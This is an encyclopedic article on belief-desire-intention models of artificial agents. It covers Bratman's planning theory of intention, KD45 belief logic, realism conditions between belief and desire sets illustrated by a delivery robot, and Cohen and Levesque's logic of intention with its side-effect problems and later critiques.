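# Belief-desire-intention models of artificial agents

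## How a belief set and a desire set limit what an agent can pursue

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent by what it takes to be possible, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. The scheme comes from the philosophy of practical reasoning, which studies how people decide what to do. Around 1990, computer scientists began to turn the scheme into formal logics, and others built programming languages and working software agents based on it. More recently, researchers have put language models inside such agents. Some have also asked which beliefs and desires, if any, describe trained AI systems that nobody designed around those concepts.

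Belief-desire-intention models use the vocabulary of everyday psychology, but applying it to a machine need not imply that the machine has a mind. *BDI Logics*, a handbook survey of the field (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), points to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means interpreting an entity's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent that chose its actions based on its beliefs and desires. Models differ in what makes "the robot believes that the lift is out of order" true of a particular robot. It may be a formula in the robot's memory, or only a pattern in its behaviour.

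An account of action needs both beliefs and desires. A delivery robot needs a destination to have a reason to go anywhere, and information about the building to choose a corridor. BDI models differ mainly in where the beliefs and desires come from, what condition relates them, and what the agent may then pursue. A model with only four possible situations and no passage of time is enough to show why the choice of condition matters.

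### What intentions add

An older view in the philosophy of action explained intention using only beliefs and desires. When someone raises her arm to signal for a cab, she wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will get her one. On this view, her intention consists only in the right relation, probably a causal one, between the movement and that desire and belief. Robert Audi and others extended the account to intentions about the future, such as an intention to fly home on Sunday, which they also treated as some compound of desire and belief.

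Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) rejected the reduction of intentions to beliefs and desires, and treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three uses of "intention", which are the intention to do something later, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. Bratman's theory starts from the first.

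Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for an agent to form such intentions in advance rather than decide each matter when it arises. First, deliberation takes time and other resources, which are often scarce when the agent has to act, so deciding early lets its reasoning guide more than its present actions. Second, agents have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) adds the case of a tie, in which people settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Their desires and beliefs don't determine which option they choose, but their later plans depend on that choice.

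Bratman illustrates this with a trip to the airport. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the plane. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing its merits with those of the other options. He then chooses between a cab and a bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost. This is ordinary reasoning from beliefs and desires, but only about the options his earlier intentions leave open.

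The example reflects two requirements. Strong consistency requires that an agent's plans be consistent with one another and with its beliefs, so that all of them could succeed if those beliefs are true. This requirement filters the agent's further options. Means-end coherence requires the agent to fill in the steps and means of a sketchy plan in good time, so the agent must keep planning. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a collection of Bratman's later essays, he regards requirements of this kind as part of what it is to have a plan, and thinks an agent that disregards them fails at practical rationality.

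Meyer and colleagues note that an option can pass the filter even if it clashes with the agent's current intentions and beliefs. Adopting the new intention would change some of the agent's beliefs, and the option is admissible if that change removes the clash.

Intentions have two more features that ordinary desires lack. First, they control conduct. If Bratman plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one, whereas a desire for a cab is only one influence among others. Second, they resist reconsideration. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an "interim report", a judgement on present information that has no authority once the information changes. Bratman thinks this comparison hides the fact that reconsidering an intention is sometimes not worth the trouble, even when it would change the agent's mind. Suppose he has chosen the theatre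 over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them. He might switch if he thought it all through again, but that would take time and effort, and he has by now made other plans around the evening.

An agent cannot deliberate carefully every time about whether to deliberate again, so it relies mostly on habit. On Bratman's account, a habit of reconsidering is reasonable when its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of the agent's rational desires is good enough. For people, he restricts this argument to cases where the agent does not stop to deliberate. Otherwise it would invite the charge of "rule-worship", which is following a generally good rule even when one can see that it gives the wrong answer. He conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the designer of an artificial planner better.

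According to Meyer and colleagues' summary of Bratman's theory, an agent drops an intention when it has achieved it, comes to believe it impossible, or abandons another intention that this one served. They also observe that the theory is only "semi-formal", because Bratman isolates the concepts and relates them to each other but gives no exact conditions under which a statement about an agent's beliefs or intentions is true.

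### Belief sets and desire sets

The logics supply those conditions, starting with beliefs and desires. Given a finite list of basic statements, a *valuation* assigns true or false to each one, and so describes one possible situation. A list of n statements has 2ⁿ valuations, so a list of two has four. In the simplest models, a possible world is just a valuation. In richer models, two worlds may have the same truth values for every basic statement but differ in what the agent believes there.

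A *compatibility relation*, which logic texts call an accessibility relation, represents an agent's beliefs. It links each situation v to every situation compatible with what the agent believes at v, and these linked situations make up the belief set B(v). Because B(v) contains situations rather than sentences, it shrinks as the agent learns more. If the agent has ruled out nothing, B(v) contains every situation. A second relation represents the agent's desires in the same way, and the desire set D(v) contains the situations compatible with everything the agent wants at v.

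Two truth clauses connect the sets with statements about the agent. For any formula φ:

- Bel φ ("the agent believes φ") is true at v exactly when φ is true at every situation in B(v).
- Des φ ("the agent desires φ") is true at v exactly when φ is true at every situation in D(v).

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, use clauses of this form for beliefs, goals and intentions. Not believing φ is different from believing that φ is false. If φ is true in some situations of B(v) and false in others, the agent has no opinion on φ. If φ varies across D(v), the agent is indifferent to it.

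So far nothing prevents absurd belief sets. The standard logic of belief, which goes by the name KD45, adds three requirements on the relation.

Seriality requires that B(v) contain at least one situation. If B(v) were empty, then by the truth clause the agent would believe every formula, even a contradiction, because there would be no situation in B(v) where the formula is false. When B(v) is not empty, φ and its negation cannot both be true at every situation in it, so the agent's beliefs are consistent.

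Transitivity means that if u is in B(v) and x is in B(u), then x is in B(v), so B(u) is a subset of B(v) for every u the agent thinks possible at v. If the agent believes φ at v, then φ is true throughout B(v) and therefore throughout each subset B(u). Bel φ is then true at every u in B(v), so the agent believes at v that it believes φ. Logicians call this positive introspection.

Euclideanness requires that if u and x are both in B(v), then x is in B(u). Suppose the agent does not believe φ at v, because φ is false at some x in B(v). That x is also in B(u) for every u in B(v), so Bel φ is false at every such u. The agent therefore believes that it does not believe φ, a property called negative introspection. If B is also transitive, B(u) equals B(v) for every u in B(v), so the agent has no doubt about what its own beliefs are.

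KD45 does not require v to belong to B(v). That property, reflexivity, would make every belief true and turn the logic into one of knowledge. A logic of belief can also omit introspection. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (2024) assumes neither property, and notes that one can add introspection by counting as possible only those states in which the agent's stored beliefs are the same as they are now. Omitting introspection by default seems sensible for machines, since a program can store a fact without storing anything about its own memory.

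Seriality is usually the only condition on belief that also applies to desire, since an agent can want something without wanting to want it. Some authors add that agents know their own wants, and Meyer and colleagues give the matching conditions for preference. In the present notation, for an agent that wants φ to believe that it wants φ, D(u) must lie inside D(v) for every u in B(v). For an agent that does not want φ to believe that it does not, D(v) must lie inside D(u) for every u in B(v).

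### A robot with four situations

Let d mean that the robot has delivered its parcel, and w that the resident has woken up. The robot believes that delivery wakes the resident, so its belief set B excludes the situation in which d is true and w is false. For simplicity, assume that B contains the three remaining situations whichever situation the robot is in, and that each desire set is also constant. B is then serial, transitive and Euclidean.

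Two versions of the robot share these beliefs. The delivery-only robot wants d and has no desire about the resident. The quiet-delivery robot wants d without w.

| Situation | Parcel | Resident | In B | In D, delivery-only | In D, quiet delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dw | delivered | awake | yes | yes | no |
| d¬w | delivered | asleep | no | yes | yes |
| ¬dw | not delivered | awake | yes | no | no |
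| ¬d¬w | not delivered | asleep | yes | no | no |

In the table, the formula d → w ("if d then w") is true in all three situations in B, so the robot believes it. The robot has no belief about whether it has made the delivery or whether the resident is awake.

Given its beliefs, the robot can pursue only the situations in B∩D, which are those it thinks possible and in which it has everything it wants. For the delivery-only robot, D is {dw, d¬w} and B∩D is {dw}, so the resident wakes in the only acceptable outcome it thinks possible. For the quiet-delivery robot, D is {d¬w} and B∩D is empty, so it believes no acceptable outcome is possible.

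This limit comes from the robot's beliefs rather than from actual conditions in the building. If the resident is a heavy sleeper, a quiet delivery is achievable, but the quiet-delivery robot still has no outcome to pursue until it revises B. The overlap also doesn't specify how to act, since {dw} is an outcome from which no route to the door can be derived.

### Three conditions on the two sets

Nothing so far relates B to D, and the quiet-delivery robot is an example of what can happen without such a relation. A *realism condition* relates the belief set to the desire or goal set. The two obvious candidates are overlap and inclusion, where either set may contain the other.

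The condition **D⊆B**, desire inside belief, requires the agent to think possible every situation compatible with its desires. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque adopted a condition of this form in their 1990 logic, in which agents choose their goals among futures they believe possible. The delivery-only robot violates the condition because d¬w is in D but not in B. Removing d¬w leaves D = {dw}. Since w is true throughout {dw}, the truth clause implies that the robot now "wants" the resident to wake up, although its wishes have not changed.

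In general, if φ is true throughout B and D is a subset of B, then φ is also true throughout D, so Bel φ implies Des φ and the agent wants whatever it believes. Meyer and colleagues call this principle "somewhat counterintuitive". They also explain why it is more acceptable in Cohen and Levesque's logic, where the agent chooses worlds from among those it thinks possible, so its beliefs have already filtered its desires. Choosing a world means accepting everything that is true in it, but not necessarily wanting each of those things.

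The result is worse for the quiet-delivery robot, because restricting {d¬w} to B leaves the empty set, and the robot then wants everything, including contradictions. If D must be serial, the robot has to give up one of its two wishes first. If it gives up delivery and keeps the wish for quiet, D becomes {d¬w, ¬d¬w}. Removing d¬w, which the robot thinks is impossible, leaves {¬d¬w}, so the robot now "wants" the parcel to stay undelivered.

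The *side-effect problem* is that an agent counts as wanting or intending whatever it believes its goal will bring about. In symbols, Des φ and Bel(φ → ψ) together yield Des ψ. In Rao and Georgeff's version of the standard dentist example, an agent believes that pain always accompanies having a tooth filled, but can have the filling as a goal without having the pain as one.

The roles that intentions play in planning count against treating a foreseen side effect as something the agent intends. If the robot intended to wake the resident, it would treat its task as unfinished when the resident slept on, and would try something else, such as ringing the bell again. The delivery-only robot does not do this. An agent who knowingly brings about pain could still be said to have chosen it in some sense. Jeremy Bentham distinguished "directly" intentional consequences from those that are only "obliquely"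 intentional, and a foreseen side effect could count as oblique. The robot can also still be held responsible for the noise. Bratman argues that our interest in responsibility may shape which actions we call intentional without changing our account of what the agent had in mind.

**The overlap condition, B∩D≠∅,** requires only that at least one situation be both compatible with the agent's desires and possible according to its beliefs. Meyer and colleagues attribute it to David Sadek and call it weak realism. The delivery-only robot meets this condition with its desire set unchanged. It believes that delivery wakes the resident, but its desire set is {dw, d¬w}. It therefore wants the delivery, which happens in both situations, but has no desire to wake the resident, since w is true in only one. This makes the robot a counterexample to the side-effect inference.

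If the belief set and the desire set overlap, an agent that believes φ does not want φ to be false, because φ must be true in any situation the two sets share. This is weaker than requiring the agent to want whatever it believes. The agent can want something it does not yet believe, but it cannot want something it believes to be false. This asymmetry is close to what the literature calls Bratman's asymmetry thesis. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) argue that how a logic expresses the thesis determines whether it can also handle the side-effect problem.

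The overlap condition rules out the quiet-delivery robot, which wants d∧¬w but believes d → w, the negation of what it wants. If D represents desires, this condition is too strict, because people can reasonably want things they believe impossible. Bratman gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. A desire set that respects both wishes contains only situations in which he does both, and his belief set contains none of those, so he fails the condition. He says that it would be irrational to *intend* both. Overlap captures what he calls strong consistency, the requirement that all of an agent's plans could succeed together if its beliefs were true. Rao and Georgeff make the same distinction, allowing desires to conflict but requiring an agent's goals, the desires it has chosen, to be consistent and achievable in its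 own view.

The condition can be too strict even for pursuit in a broad sense. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two video games, one with each hand, and in each game steers a missile at a target. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and hitting either one earns a reward. Trying for both is sensible, because it raises his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally, but he could not rationally have intended to hit each of them. So a rational agent can try for things it knows to be incompatible, and a joint consistency condition applies to its intentions but not to everything it is trying to do.

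Overlap has a drawback too, since it does not require the robot to want the means to its goals. Suppose the robot also believes that it can deliver only if it rings the bell. By Bratman's demand for means-end coherence, a robot that plans to deliver should then come to intend to ring. In the static model, though, "if I deliver, I will have rung" has the same form as "if I deliver, the resident will have woken". D⊆B makes the robot want both the ringing and the waking, while overlap does not require it to want either. No condition based only on which situations belong to B and D can distinguish the means from the side effect, because the sets record which things go together but not which one the robot does for the sake of the other.

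The reverse inclusion, B⊆D, means that the agent already believes everything it wants, because any φ true throughout D is also true throughout B. The delivery-only robot violates this condition because it considers the two situations without a delivery possible but does not want them. There are two ways to make the robot satisfy the condition, and both leave it with nothing to pursue. One is to shrink B to {dw}, so that the robot believes it has already delivered the parcel. The other is to enlarge D until it includes all of B, so that the robot no longer wants the delivery.

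The problem arises because the belief and desire sets leave out time. An agent with a task normally wants a delivery that it believes is possible, but has no reason to want one that it believes has already happened. Rao and Georgeff model beliefs, goals and intentions over branching futures, so they can require an agent to believe that its goal is achievable without requiring it to believe that the goal is already true. They call this condition "strong realism", but Meyer and colleagues use the same term for Cohen and Levesque's condition, which is roughly the reverse.

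### Wanting what follows from what one wants

Under every realism condition, the truth clauses make an agent's desires closed under logical consequence. If the agent wants φ, and φ logically entails ψ, then it also wants ψ, because ψ is true wherever φ is and φ is true throughout the desire set. The agent also wants every tautology, and if it wants φ and wants ψ, it wants φ and ψ together.

Belief has the same closure property, although nobody believes all the theorems that follow from the axioms they accept. One can defend closure of belief as an idealisation of what the agent would believe if it had unlimited time to reason. That defence is harder to apply to desire. The delivery-only robot wants d, so by closure it wants "d or w", which someone could satisfy by waking the resident and leaving the parcel in the van. More reasoning would not make that result attractive. Desires for combinations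 cause a similar problem. Someone may want a parcel to arrive and the recipient to sign for it, and prefer no delivery to an unsigned one, but closure implies that this person wants the delivery, with no condition about the signature.

What the robot must want also depends on which situations the modeller includes. Under the overlap condition, the delivery-only robot could want d without wanting w because the model still included d¬w, which the robot could desire even while believing it impossible. If the modeller had left d¬w out because deliveries in this building always wake people, no desire set could contain it. Wanting d would then logically entail wanting w, whatever the realism condition.

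One way to avoid this problem is to replace the single desire set with a neighbourhood model, which lists the propositions the agent wants in each situation. The list need not include the consequences of those propositions. Meyer and colleagues report that Su, Sattar, Lin and Reynolds (2007) used structures of this kind to block the dentist inference while keeping beliefs and preferences consistent with each other. This gave up monotony, the step from preferring φ∧ψ to preferring φ and preferring ψ, which Meyer and colleagues count as a drawback. Given the case of the unsigned parcel, the loss may be part of the benefit, but a robot that wants a quiet delivery presumably also wants a delivery, and such a model no longer guarantees this.

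Defining desire differently can introduce other unwanted inferences. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) defines desire by ranking situations by how desirable they are. Under its basic definition, an agent that desires φ also desires φ∧ψ. The paper compares this with the "open" reading of permission, under which permission to enter a park includes permission to enter it whistling. Similarly, if the robot desires a delivery, it also desires a delivery that wakes the resident. The side-effect problem therefore returns, even without any belief about side effects. The paper then defines a "strong desire" for which the inference from φ to φ∧ψ is invalid, so the robot can strongly desire the delivery without strongly desiring both the delivery and the waking.

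## Cohen and Levesque: goals chosen among futures believed possible

Keeping the delivery robot's desire set inside its belief set had the unwelcome effect of making the robot "want" the resident to wake up. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, accepted this restriction anyway and explained intention by what an agent holds on to over time. In their account, an agent chooses whole futures, including the parts it doesn't care about, but intends only some of what it has chosen. They offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action.

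### Histories and choices

In this theory, a possible world is a single complete course of events. Creel (2005) sets out the original formalism in the thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, treating each world as a function from integers, which stand for times, to events. Formulas are true or false at a world and a time. Because worlds don't branch, an agent that doesn't know what will happen next has several worlds with different futures in its belief set. Meyer and colleagues call this "epistemically branching" time.

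Belief obeys KD45. A second operator, which Cohen and Levesque write as GOAL and Meyer and colleagues write as Pref, works like the desire operator of the static model, but with a preference set P in place of the desire set. P must be a nonempty subset of the belief set B. "Choice" describes this operator better than "preference", which suggests a wish, because the agent selects which of the futures it believes possible it will pursue. The theory leaves out desires that the agent has not selected.

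As in the static model, P⊆B means that the agent prefers whatever it believes. Adding time makes this easier to accept for beliefs about the present. A robot that believes the parcel is in its van must prefer that the parcel be there now, but it can prefer futures in which the parcel is at the resident's door an hour later. The consequence is harder to accept for beliefs about the future. If the robot believes the sun will rise tomorrow, every future it can choose contains the sunrise, so it has chosen the sunrise too.

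### From choice to intention

The definitions need a few temporal operators. Fφ means that φ is true now or at some later time, and Gφ means that φ is true from now on. The formula φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true. Happ(α, φ) means that the agent is about to do α and that φ is true afterwards. With these, Meyer and colleagues build intention in three steps:

1. AGoal φ = Pref Fφ ∧ Bel ¬φ. The agent has an *achievement goal* that φ if φ eventually becomes true in every future it prefers and it believes that φ is false now.
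2. PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ)). The goal is *persistent* if the agent keeps it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
3. Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F∃α Happ(α, φ). The agent *intends* φ if it also believes that some action of its own will at some point bring φ about.

Suppose the robot sets out at nine with the parcel in its van. It believes that it has not yet delivered the parcel, and it has chosen futures in which the parcel is delivered, so delivery is an achievement goal. The goal is persistent if the robot keeps it despite a blocked corridor and a broken lift, until its scanner confirms the delivery or it learns that the building has burned down. If the robot also believes at nine that its own actions will get the parcel to the door, it intends the delivery.

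The requirement that the agent believe φ to be false removes some of the closure problems of the static model. Preferences are still closed under logical consequence, but persistent goals are not. Suppose the robot intends to deliver the parcel and believes that the resident is already awake. It has no persistent goal that "the parcel is delivered or the resident is awake", because it believes this is already true. If it believes the resident is still asleep, however, it has that persistent goal as well as the goal of delivering the parcel.

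The second step depends on what the agent goes on to do, not only on its state of mind at the time. Creel points out that an agent need not be aware of this part of the definition and may therefore be wrong about its own commitments. Meyer and colleagues say that if agents always know their own preferences, they also know their persistent goals and intentions. That does not follow from the definition as it stands, because an agent can know what it prefers today and still wrongly expect to lose interest tomorrow.

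### What the textbook version leaves out

The three-step version simplifies the 1990 theory in two ways. First, it lets an agent drop a persistent goal only on believing it achieved or impossible, which is too rigid for goals that serve other goals. Meyer and colleagues describe a student who comes back to the dormitory late at night without a key and starts planning to climb the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but she no longer has any reason to. The 1990 theory therefore also has a version of commitment in which the agent keeps the goal until Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ ∨ ψ, where ψ is some further condition, such as the door's being open.

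The theory doesn't restrict ψ, and Meyer and colleagues note that this makes it hard to prove anything beyond specific cases. How much the definition requires depends on which ψ is chosen. If ψ is a tautology, for example, the persistence requirement is satisfied at once and every achievement goal counts as persistent.

The other simplification concerns the object of the intention. Creel gives the original definitions, which distinguish intending an action from intending a state of affairs. An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing it was about to do it. An agent intends that φ if it has the persistent goal of having brought φ about by some action, after believing that some action of its own would bring φ about and without having ruled out that it would be this one.

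These additions keep accidents from counting as success. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a man who intends to kill his uncle is so agitated while driving to the uncle's house that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Under the textbook version, the man's goal is only that his uncle be dead, so running him over achieves it. Under the original, he has not done what he intended, because just before the collision he did not believe he was about to kill his uncle.

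### The dentist and the bomber

A patient intends to have a tooth filled. She thinks only two futures are possible, one in which she has the filling and feels pain, and one in which she stays at home and feels none. She chooses the first. Pain then occurs in every future she prefers, and she believes she is not in pain yet, so pain is one of her achievement goals. She could not have avoided this by wishing for a painless filling, because P⊆B limits her choice to futures she believes possible, and none of them includes one.

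The pain is also a persistent goal only if she keeps it as a goal until she believes either that she is in pain or that she never will be. Suppose she reads in the waiting room about an anaesthetic that sometimes works. She now believes a painless filling is possible, and she adds futures with one to those she prefers. Pain no longer occurs in all her preferred futures, so she has dropped it as an achievement goal without believing that she is in pain or that she never will be. She therefore never had a persistent goal of being in pain, and never intended it. She has kept her goal of having the tooth filled throughout.

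This works only because she is unsure whether the anaesthetic will work. If the dentist convinces her that it always does, and the formula stands for pain from this filling, she now believes the formula will never be true. That belief is one of the two permitted grounds for giving up a persistent goal, so by the definition she was committed to the pain until the dentist reassured her.

Bratman's 1987 book gives a harder example in which two bombers want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to do it by bombing a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory next to a school, and he knows that his bombs will also kill the children there. Bratman holds that only Terror Bomber intends the deaths, and he argues for this from the roles that intentions play in planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children.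 He will reject an otherwise useful troop movement if it would lead the enemy to evacuate them, and if they survive the raid he will be inclined to try again. Strategic Bomber does none of this, although he is just as certain that the children will die.

Under P⊆B both men choose only futures in which the children die, and both believe that the children are alive now, so both have the deaths as an achievement goal. The theory can distinguish the two men if, for example, both hear that the school may have been evacuated. Strategic Bomber will then accept futures in which he destroys the factory and the children are elsewhere, while Terror Bomber still chooses only futures in which they die.

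### When the belief never changes

Now suppose the patient is certain, from the morning until the end of her appointment, that a filling always hurts. As long as the filling is her goal, it occurs in every future she prefers. Those futures all lie in her belief set, so the filling hurts in each of them. She keeps believing that she is not in pain yet, so pain is an achievement goal throughout. She drops that goal only when she believes that the dentist has filled her tooth, and then she also believes that it has hurt. The pain is therefore a persistent goal. She also believes that she will cause it by going through with the appointment, so in the textbook version she intends it.

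Creel lists the general inference as invalid even here. An agent can have a persistent goal that φ, and always believe that φ always implies ψ, without having a persistent goal that ψ. This is correct, because the inference fails in several cases. The patient may already have toothache, so pain is nothing to be achieved. She may become unsure whether what she feels counts as pain. Or the dentist may retire, and she gives up on the filling as impossible and loses the goal of pain with it, while believing that plenty of other things could still hurt her. None of these cases involves the reason we would deny that she intends the pain, which is that she isn't going to the dentist for it. On this account, her intentions this morning also depend on whether the appointment goes ahead this afternoon.

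The same is true of Strategic Bomber. If he never doubts that the children are in the school, and his bombs fall as planned, then under the textbook definition he intends to kill them, just as Terror Bomber does. Yet the differences Bratman describes exist before either man takes off. They concern what each *would* do if the children moved or survived, which can't be represented in a single line of events where neither happens.

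The escape clause makes this problem worse. Agents need the clause because they should drop a means when it no longer serves its end, as the student at the wall shows. But let ψ be the condition that the patient has given up the filling or no longer believes that it will hurt. If she is sure that she isn't in pain before the filling starts, pain is then a persistent goal relative to ψ, even for the patient who read about the anaesthetic. She keeps the goal as long as the filling is her goal and she expects it to hurt, just as the student keeps the goal of climbing as long as climbing is her way in. A clause loose enough to cover means also covers side effects, unless the theory separately records that the student climbs in order to get in and that the patient does not suffer in order to have her tooth filled.

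So persistence solves the side-effect problem only for agents whose beliefs happen to change. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) revise the theory in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, but concede that a trace of the problem remains in both the original and their own version.

### Loosening the tie between belief and choice

Pain becomes a goal because of the condition P⊆B, so one can weaken that condition. Sadek requires only that P and B overlap. The patient's preferred futures may then include a painless filling as well as a painful one, although she thinks the painless one impossible, and pain need not be an achievement goal at any point. Unlike the appeal to persistence, this works however firm her belief is. The agent also no longer has to choose that the sun will rise, because beliefs about the future no longer turn into preferences.

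But the overlap condition changes what the preference set is. P⊆B suits a set of choices, since nobody can decide on a future they have already ruled out. Under the overlap condition, P looks more like a set of wishes, and the only constraint is that the agent thinks it could satisfy them all at once. The theory then needs another account of what the agent has settled on.

The neighbourhood semantics of Su and colleagues also keeps the pain from becoming a goal, but it gives up monotony, the step from preferring φ∧ψ to preferring each part. Persistent goals in the original theory don't allow that step either, though for a different reason. A traveller whose persistent goal is to be in Paris with her luggage may lack the persistent goal of being in Paris because she is already there and her luggage isn't. In the neighbourhood models, she can be at home in London with her luggage and prefer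 to be in Paris with it, yet have no preference for being in Paris, which is hard to make sense of in someone planning a journey.

### What counts as achieving a goal, and by whom

Another group of repairs concerns the definitions of goal and intention. Herzig and Longin start from the fact that an agent can drop a goal as achieved only if it *believes* it has achieved it. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a general who sends a message to another general and believes he will never find out whether it arrived. In the original theory, he can have the achievement goal that the message arrive, although he expects never to be able to drop it as achieved. Herzig and Lorini's course notes *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (2009) give a more extreme case, the goal that φ be true without one's believing it. For example, someone might want her friends to be planning a surprise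 party that she doesn't suspect. Her goal is consistent, but she can never believe she has achieved it.

Herzig and Longin therefore replace the achievement goal with Pref F Bel φ ∧ ¬Bel φ. The agent does not yet believe φ and chooses futures in which it comes to believe it. The general no longer has a goal that the message arrive, because he does not expect ever to believe that it has arrived.

The second half of the formula matters for the robot from the four situations, which had no belief about whether it had delivered its parcel. In the original theory, it cannot have delivery as an achievement goal because it does not believe the parcel is undelivered. With the new definition it can, and it will keep trying until it believes the parcel has arrived. However, the formula does not require φ to be true in the futures where the agent believes it. A robot that expects its scanner to report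 a delivery whatever happens could meet the condition while the parcel is still in the van.

The clause about the agent's own action has drawn objections from both sides. Sadek and Bretier found it too strong for cooperation, where an agent often gets what it wants by prompting someone else to act. If the robot rings the porter and the porter carries the parcel up, the robot's action did not itself put the parcel at the door. Their version requires only that the agent prefer to do something after which φ eventually holds.

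Herzig and Lorini find this definition of intention too weak, because it does not require the action to cause the result. If I always have breakfast immediately before sunrise, I believe that an action of mine will be followed by sunshine. I already have the sunrise as a persistent goal, because I expect it and it hasn't happened yet. It follows that I intend the sun to come out. To fix this, they require the agent to believe that everyone else, including nature, will not bring about φ. This rules out intending the sunrise, but it doesn't rule out intending side effects, since the robot may well believe that nobody and nothing else will wake the resident.

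Sadek and Bretier also considered a stronger commitment, under which an agent that intends φ must want to perform every action it believes would lead to φ. Herzig and Longin objected that this includes illegal and ruinously expensive actions. In Meyer and colleagues' example, someone who intends to spend a weekend in Paris would be committed to stealing a car if a rail strike left no other way to get there. If there were several ways to reach the goal, the agent would have to want to take them all. Means-end coherence requires only that the agent settle on some adequate means in time.

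Herzig and Lorini show that the theory also doesn't need a separate definition of persistence. They assume that an agent does not forget its choices when an event occurs that those choices allowed for. An achievement goal therefore survives every such event until the agent believes it achieved, and only a surprising event can make the agent revise it. This removes the unspecified ψ, but it also gives up the 1990 answer to the side-effect problem. If the patient expects to go on believing that fillings hurt, the pain is an achievement goal like the filling, and both now persist by the same rule.

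### Singh's critique

Munindar Singh published a detailed critique of the theory in 1992, which Creel takes as the starting point for his revision. Singh first criticizes a theorem linking commitment to results. Under this theorem, if an agent has a persistent goal that φ, is never wrong when it believes φ, and will not come to believe φ impossible before dropping the goal, then φ eventually becomes true. The proof relies on the assumption, called "no infinite persistence", that every agent eventually gives up each of its goals. Before giving up this one, the agent must believe that φ is true or that it never will be. The theorem's conditions rule out the second belief, so the agent at some point believes φ, and since it is never wrong about that, φ is true.

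Singh applies this to his "favorite implausible proposition", that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh can easily have this as a persistent goal. He can avoid ever believing that Kohl will never get there, and he can be reliable about whether Kohl is there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even though neither man has tried to bring this about and Kohl doesn't know of Singh's goal.

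The fault lies in the assumption, which stops agents from holding a goal forever but does not require them to act on it. It therefore excludes the most likely history, in which Singh keeps his idle goal and Kohl stays in Bonn. Creel and colleagues add an assumption of "no infinite deferral", which says that an agent with a persistent goal that it won't abandon as impossible must eventually form a definite plan and believe that it is now carrying out that plan. Results then at least come about through action, but this is one more condition imposed on the models, and nothing in the definition of commitment explains why a committed agent eventually acts.

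Singh's second objection is that the original theory does not let an agent intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. It defines an intention to ring a bell as a persistent goal of having just rung it in the right way. A robot that has just done so believes this is already true, so it cannot have it as a goal. Creel and colleagues answer that agents intend actions for their outcomes, and that the outcomes differ. Someone who sounds an alarm a second time means to warn the people within earshot now, not those who were there a second ago. Creel admits in a thesis that an agent still cannot intend the same action with the same outcome twice in a row, but argues that a program with even basic planning never has to.

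The third objection is more damaging for a theory inspired by Bratman. The original definition requires the agent to have believed, immediately before acting, that the whole course of action was about to happen. An agent that has two errands and doesn't know which it will finish first cannot have this belief, so it cannot properly intend both. Yet Bratman introduced partial plans because people settle on ends before they know the steps. Creel and colleagues distinguish a weak intention, which is a persistent goal of having oneself brought about some result, from a strong one, which adds the belief that a particular action is about to achieve it. An agent can hold many weak intentions and interleave the work on them.

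### Whether this is still Bratman's notion of intention

Bratman argued that intention is not reducible to belief and desire, so Meyer and colleagues find it surprising that a formal version of his theory should define intention from belief, preference, time and action. The conflict is smaller than it looks because preferences in this theory, unlike desires, must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. The preference operator, Pref, therefore already has much of what Bratman thought distinguishes intentions from desires. The definition of intention also adds persistence, which older belief-desire accounts left out.

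The theory's treatment of changes of mind is a better reason to think that it departs from Bratman. Suppose someone intends to go to the theatre but reconsiders at six o'clock and stays at home, without believing that she has seen the play or that she never could. Under the definition without an escape clause, she never had an intention to drop, because her goal was not persistent. For Bratman, she did intend to go, and the intention shaped her other plans for the evening until she reconsidered it, perhaps quite reasonably. The escape clause can restore her intention if ψ is the condition that she has changed her mind. But every goal that anyone abandons would satisfy such a clause, so commitment would no longer differ from mere preference. Bratman also uses the agent's present commitment to help explain why the goal persists, whereas this theory defines commitment as that persistence. Singh's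 *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* criticises the definition on related grounds, arguing that a theory of commitment has to connect it with what is rational for agents of limited capacity.

The theory also does not explain how intentions become more detailed. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a trip to Paris, where the traveller first intends only to go, then decides to take the train, and then decides to take a taxi to the station. An agent in the 1990 logic can have all of these intentions, but the logic does not connect the general one with the specific ones that fill it in.

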